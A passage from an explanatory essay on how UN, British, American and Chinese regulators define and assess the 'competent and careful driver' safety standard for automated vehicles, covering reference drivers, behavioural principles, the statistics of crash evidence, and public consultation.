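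The texts contain few pass-or-fail tests. According to UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's delegate, who co-chaired the drafting group, told the World Forum in March that the texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring. One advantage is flexibility, because Regulation No. 185 covers buses and lorries as well as cars, and a braking test that suited one vehicle might be far too easy or impossible for another. If there were a fixed list of tests, manufacturers might also tune their software to pass it.

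The disadvantage is that two authorities could accept quite different driving. In January, Britain's delegate told Switzerland's delegate, who had asked, that the rules on the competence of approval authorities applied only to the authority granting an approval, not to authorities that receive another country's approvals. A country without a further check of its own may therefore depend on the judgement of foreign officials. In September, Britain also reported that some of the regulation's requirements had no provisions for assessing them, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

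### Reference drivers or lists of behaviours

UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) summarises guidance that Britain proposed on 31 May 2026 on how to apply the clause. Manufacturers would explain what they take "competent and careful" to mean and how they apply it. They could compare the vehicle with a reference driver, or list the behaviours of a good driver and show that the vehicle behaves the same way.

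The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose an automated car follows 0.8 seconds behind another vehicle and responds to braking in 0.2 seconds. If both vehicles brake equally hard from the same speed, the automated car has 0.6 seconds to spare. A careful person who follows at 2 seconds and takes 1.5 seconds to respond has 0.5 seconds to spare. The automated car therefore does better than this reference driver, but it would fail a list of required behaviours that included a two-second gap. Neither method considers how the driver in front feels about being followed so closely.

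The standard also depends on which reference driver is used. The two simulated drivers in Regulation No. 157 give different results for which crashes a careful person could prevent, and a manufacturer has a reason to prefer the more lenient one. The July revision of UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers combine methods, presumes none of them to be better, and says manufacturers should select and interpret data on human drivers appropriately. Requiring a vehicle to pass by both methods would make it harder to pick a convenient benchmark, but the guidance only permits combining them.

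Regulation No. 185 may come into force before the guidance is adopted. The World Forum could adopt the guidance in March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026). Delegates are still discussing the subject, and the agenda for a meeting that opens in The Hague on 7 December 2026 includes "competent and careful driver assessments", as GlobalAutoRegs reports.

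### How Britain chose its standard

In Britain, a vehicle also needs authorisation under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 after it receives type approval, which will include the UN requirements. The Secretary of State for Transport authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. In judging safety, the minister must have particular regard to a Statement of Safety Principles. The Department for Transport published a draft of the statement on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 9 September. The final version may differ.

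The Act sets two aims for the statement. Automated vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and their use should make British roads safer than they would otherwise be. The Law Commissions, which advise on legal reform, had earlier considered three standards:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who doesn't cause a crash through their own fault
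- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who responded to the Law Commissions agreed that automated vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed on other points. When an earlier government proposed the competent and careful standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that automated vehicles could meet this one or that it would reduce collisions.

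The Act allows a higher standard, but the draft requires only safety "equivalent" to that of a careful and competent driver. The department argues that such a driver is already better than the average driver. It also warns that a higher standard would go beyond the UN rules and delay vehicles that could save lives. This argument is reasonable if the vehicles would be safer than the drivers they replace.

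The department also argues, less convincingly, that nobody has defined a standard higher than careful and competent. Yet it admits that no clear definition of careful and competent emerged from its own call for evidence. If a list of behaviours can define that standard, a stricter list could define a higher one, for instance by requiring the vehicle to respond to a hazard half a second sooner.

### Five themes and ten principles

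The department drew the behaviours mainly from a call for evidence in summer 2025 and from workshops with the public. It asked people what careful and competent driving looks like, then grouped their answers into five themes. In the draft, it turned these themes into principles and added others on fairness and on matters specific to automated vehicles. The principles below are grouped by theme and numbered as in the draft.

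| Theme | Principles |
|---|---|
| Obeying traffic rules | 1. Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code |
| Vehicle control | 2. Keep control at all times |
| Hazard anticipation, perception and reaction | 3. Predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively |
| Adaptability to road conditions | 4. Adapt to the road and weather |
| Interaction with other road users | 5. Behave predictably; 7. Interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk; 8. Interact safely with emergency services |
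| Fairness between road users | 6. Improve road safety for all |
| Matters specific to automated vehicles | 9. Operate only within the vehicle's designed limits; 10. Take account of the territory where it operates |

Few people would object to these principles, but they don't include any numbers for engineers to work with. They also aren't ranked, so they don't settle what a vehicle should do when two conflict. A car that keeps to the speed limit on a road where most people exceed it follows principle 1, but other drivers may not find it predictable. The explanation of principle 1 mentions speed limits, which suggests that obeying the law should take priority.

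Principle 6 rules out a "disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". Suppose automated vehicles cut serious injuries to car occupants in a city from 100 a year to 50 but raised those to cyclists from 20 to 30. The total would fall by a third even though serious injuries to cyclists rose by half. An overall crash rate would not show this, so the principle adds a check that an ordinary outcome standard lacks. Officials would still have to decide how large an increase is disproportionate.

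Officials also need a way to test driving behaviour. Britain's driving-test agency and its vehicle approval agency have adapted the framework that driving examiners use, initially to assess commercial pilot services. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more demanding standard for motorway systems, which would compare them with a driver good enough to enter examiner training. "A competent and careful driver" could therefore mean anyone from a newly qualified driver to a future examiner.

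### Why the draft has no numerical target

Some people suggested setting a target, such as requiring automated vehicles to have a certain percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department rejected this because early British services will be too small to produce enough data, crash records vary in quality between areas, and the results would arrive after the decision to authorise a vehicle.

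A rough calculation supports the first reason. In the American benchmark used earlier, human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles. A company's vehicles would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show, with 95% confidence, that their rate was lower. A hundred cars that each drove 40,000 miles a year would take more than three and a half years to cover that distance.

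Showing that a vehicle matches a careful driver would take much longer. In Waymo's simulations of fatal crashes, a sober and constantly attentive driver cut the risk of serious injury by 84%. If that driver's rate of serious crashes were also 84% lower, showing a match would take about 89 million miles without a serious crash, or 22 years with the same hundred cars. Waymo's record of roughly three serious crashes in 271 million miles would only just meet this standard.

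So the department has to authorise vehicles based on their behaviour. It assumes that vehicles with the right behaviours will be as safe as careful and competent drivers and will improve road safety overall. That is plausible, but a vehicle can drive well in an assessment and still have a rare, dangerous fault. The Act requires the government to monitor automated vehicles and publish its conclusions each year, so it may find out whether the assumption was right.

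Near misses could provide earlier warnings. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the European Commission presented tests of near-miss measures on recordings that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished a crash from a stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time, and time to collision about 83%. The recordings were of human drivers, so the results may not hold for automated vehicles.

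### What the public workshops found

The department also commissioned deliberative research, in which members of the public discuss a question instead of just answering a survey. Researchers held six workshops in three places in the UK to explore what people understood by "careful and competent" and whether it was an appropriate standard for automated vehicles.

Participants gave moderate support to the "competent and careful driver" standard. They accepted it more readily when it was clear that the standard required better than average driving, but often found the phrase ambiguous without an explanation. They described good driving more in terms of behaviours, such as anticipating hazards and choosing a suitable speed for the conditions, than statistics or outcomes. One participant suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark, and others liked the idea.

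The department uses these results to support its choice of behaviours rather than numerical standards. But people asked to describe a careful driver will naturally describe how that person drives. They might still care more about crash rates when deciding whether to let automated vehicles onto their street, and one participant suggested a numerical standard.

Six workshops can reveal people's reasons and misunderstandings, but they can't measure how many people in the country support the standard. The department also cites a survey by DG Cities, which found that making automated vehicles safer than careful and competent drivers could significantly increase public support. The workshops and the survey are compatible, because people may find the proposed standard acceptable and still prefer a higher one.

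### Local law and local habits

Under Principle 10, if a company uses data on human drivers, the data should come from comparable places and circumstances. The data should also be sufficiently representative of drivers in Great Britain who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow traffic rules.

This approach combines recordings with a legal filter. In the American video of stop signs, the filter would keep only the 38% of passages in which drivers stopped fully. An automated vehicle trained on those passages would stop every time. It could still learn from the recordings how people approach the line and how long they look, but the law would determine whether it stops.

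The filter is harder to apply to following distance. Britain's Highway Code advises a gap of at least two seconds on fast roads, but a driver who leaves less doesn't automatically break the law. If the advice counts as a traffic rule, researchers would have to discard most motorway driving data. More than three-quarters of the Michigan drivers Huang and colleagues studied kept an average gap of under two seconds on highways, and British drivers may be similar. If the advice doesn't count as a rule, a company could use a much shorter gap and still claim to copy rule-abiding drivers. The final statement should specify whether the advice counts as a rule.

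The UN guidance more loosely requires manufacturers to account for "national specificities". Some of these are official rules or advice. For example, Britain's Highway Code advises drivers to give way to people waiting to cross a side road, and a vehicle developed elsewhere has to be designed to take this into account. Others are habits, such as drivers not giving way in that situation. Under Principle 1, automated vehicles should follow the Highway Code and give way, but they still have to anticipate that human drivers may not. National averages can also hide local differences, since people in a small town may drive very differently from people in central London.

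### American tests and Chinese detail

The United States is trying to write the kind of tests that the UN texts mostly avoid. NHTSA began work on performance requirements for automated driving systems on 10 March 2026, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). US vehicle safety standards must be practicable and objective. NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison said in an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) that a manufacturer should "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies.

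"Competent and careful" gives no such certainty. NHTSA instead wants to identify "behavioral competencies", each with repeatable tests and measures that predict and track safety, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). For example, a test could require a car to remain stopped for a school bus until the bus's stop arm folds away. This would be easy to grade, but testing the car alone would have missed the remote assistant's mistake in Austin. NHTSA may cover remote assistance in new guidance, which will be voluntary.

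The timetable looks optimistic. Morrison wants to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, but NHTSA had not yet proposed any by July 2026, and Sidley doubts that it will finish in time. The agency has also begun a three-year, $5 million partnership with an affiliate of SAE International to develop a performance standard, according to *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026). If the partnership lasts the full three years from July 2026, it will end about six months after Trump's term.

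NHTSA sets conditions for individual companies. It has allowed Zoox, which makes robotaxis without ordinary driving controls, to deploy up to 2,500 a year for two years. NHTSA can adjust the operating conditions for such vehicles as the technology changes. This lets it respond quickly to a problem, but two companies could end up with different conditions, and outsiders have less time to comment on quick changes.

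The agency is also pressing developers to solve the more urgent problem of driverless vehicles interfering with emergency responders. In a letter on 8 July, it warned them that the vehicles had entered emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares and traffic cones. The letter set no performance standard, but a bill from Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, would require NHTSA to write one within two years.

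The US government voted for the UN's global technical regulation, but NHTSA may adopt only parts of it. The regulation has officials judge a safety case as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with a US law that requires objective tests.

China issued its own safety rules in August 2026. Its delegate told a UN meeting in January that the national regulation was based on the UN's draft global text, with "additional and more detailed provisions". The extra detail could make officials' decisions more consistent, but it could also make vehicles approved elsewhere harder to sell in China, which would undo some of the benefit of a global text.

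### Who should decide

Under the UN texts, the manufacturer first proposes what a competent and careful driver would do. Companies already make similar judgements. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo can decide whether the remaining risk in a new deployment is acceptable. A company must make some judgement before asking others to approve its vehicle, but it has the same conflict of interest as the manufacturers who supply experts to committees. Officials can correct for that only if they have enough expertise and data to challenge the company's case.

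Officials have a better claim to make the final decision when an elected government can overrule them. In Britain, Parliament set the aims and a minister authorises the vehicles. The UN groups are less directly accountable to voters. Government delegates lead the new workshop on applying the rules, but its secretaries come from OICA, which represents carmakers, and the TÜV Association, which represents inspection companies. Both organisations have a commercial interest in the result.

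Other organisations can take part. The European Transport Safety Council joined four governments in proposing stronger warnings when a system hands control back to a person. The group Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Delegates asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and agreed to discuss the proposal further, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026). These examples show that campaigners can have their proposals considered, but few ordinary pedestrians would know where to make one.

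Britain's consultation was open to everyone and required no technical expertise. People who respond to consultations usually have a strong interest in the subject, so the workshops are a useful addition. However, the workshops focused on a phrase, while the disputes are mostly about what it means in practice. Future workshops could ask how long a car should wait behind a cyclist, or how much delay to drivers is worth a given reduction in risk to people crossing the road. Engineers could then use the answers to work out gaps and braking. A minister should approve the result and publish the reasons, so that voters know whom to hold responsible.

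### What the rules ask of human drivers and roads

These texts place few requirements on human drivers. The UN rules bind manufacturers, and all ten British principles concern the automated vehicle. Britain's separate road safety strategy aims to cut deaths and serious injuries by 65% by 2035, partly by designing roads and vehicles to protect people from human error. Nyholm and Smids would want governments to plan such changes together with the standard for automated vehicles, but measures such as intelligent speed assistance are in other laws.

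Under a proposal from Japan, automated vehicles would carry special lamps at the front and rear that show when the system is driving, and human drivers would have to learn this new signal. GlobalAutoRegs reports that about 70% of people surveyed in Japan, Britain, the United States and Germany supported making automated driving visible from outside. The lamps might help other drivers expect the vehicle to stop fully at a stop sign. They would also make cautious vehicles easier to exploit, so it would be sensible to test them on a few streets before requiring them everywhere.

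Mullin's bill would let public authorities order automated vehicles to avoid an area for up to 72 hours during an emergency, and companies would have two minutes to comply. That could keep robotaxis away from a fire, but it would give the authorities a new task, because somebody would have to send the order while the emergency was unfolding. Morrison already complains that emergency crews don't bring extra people to deal with driverless cars.
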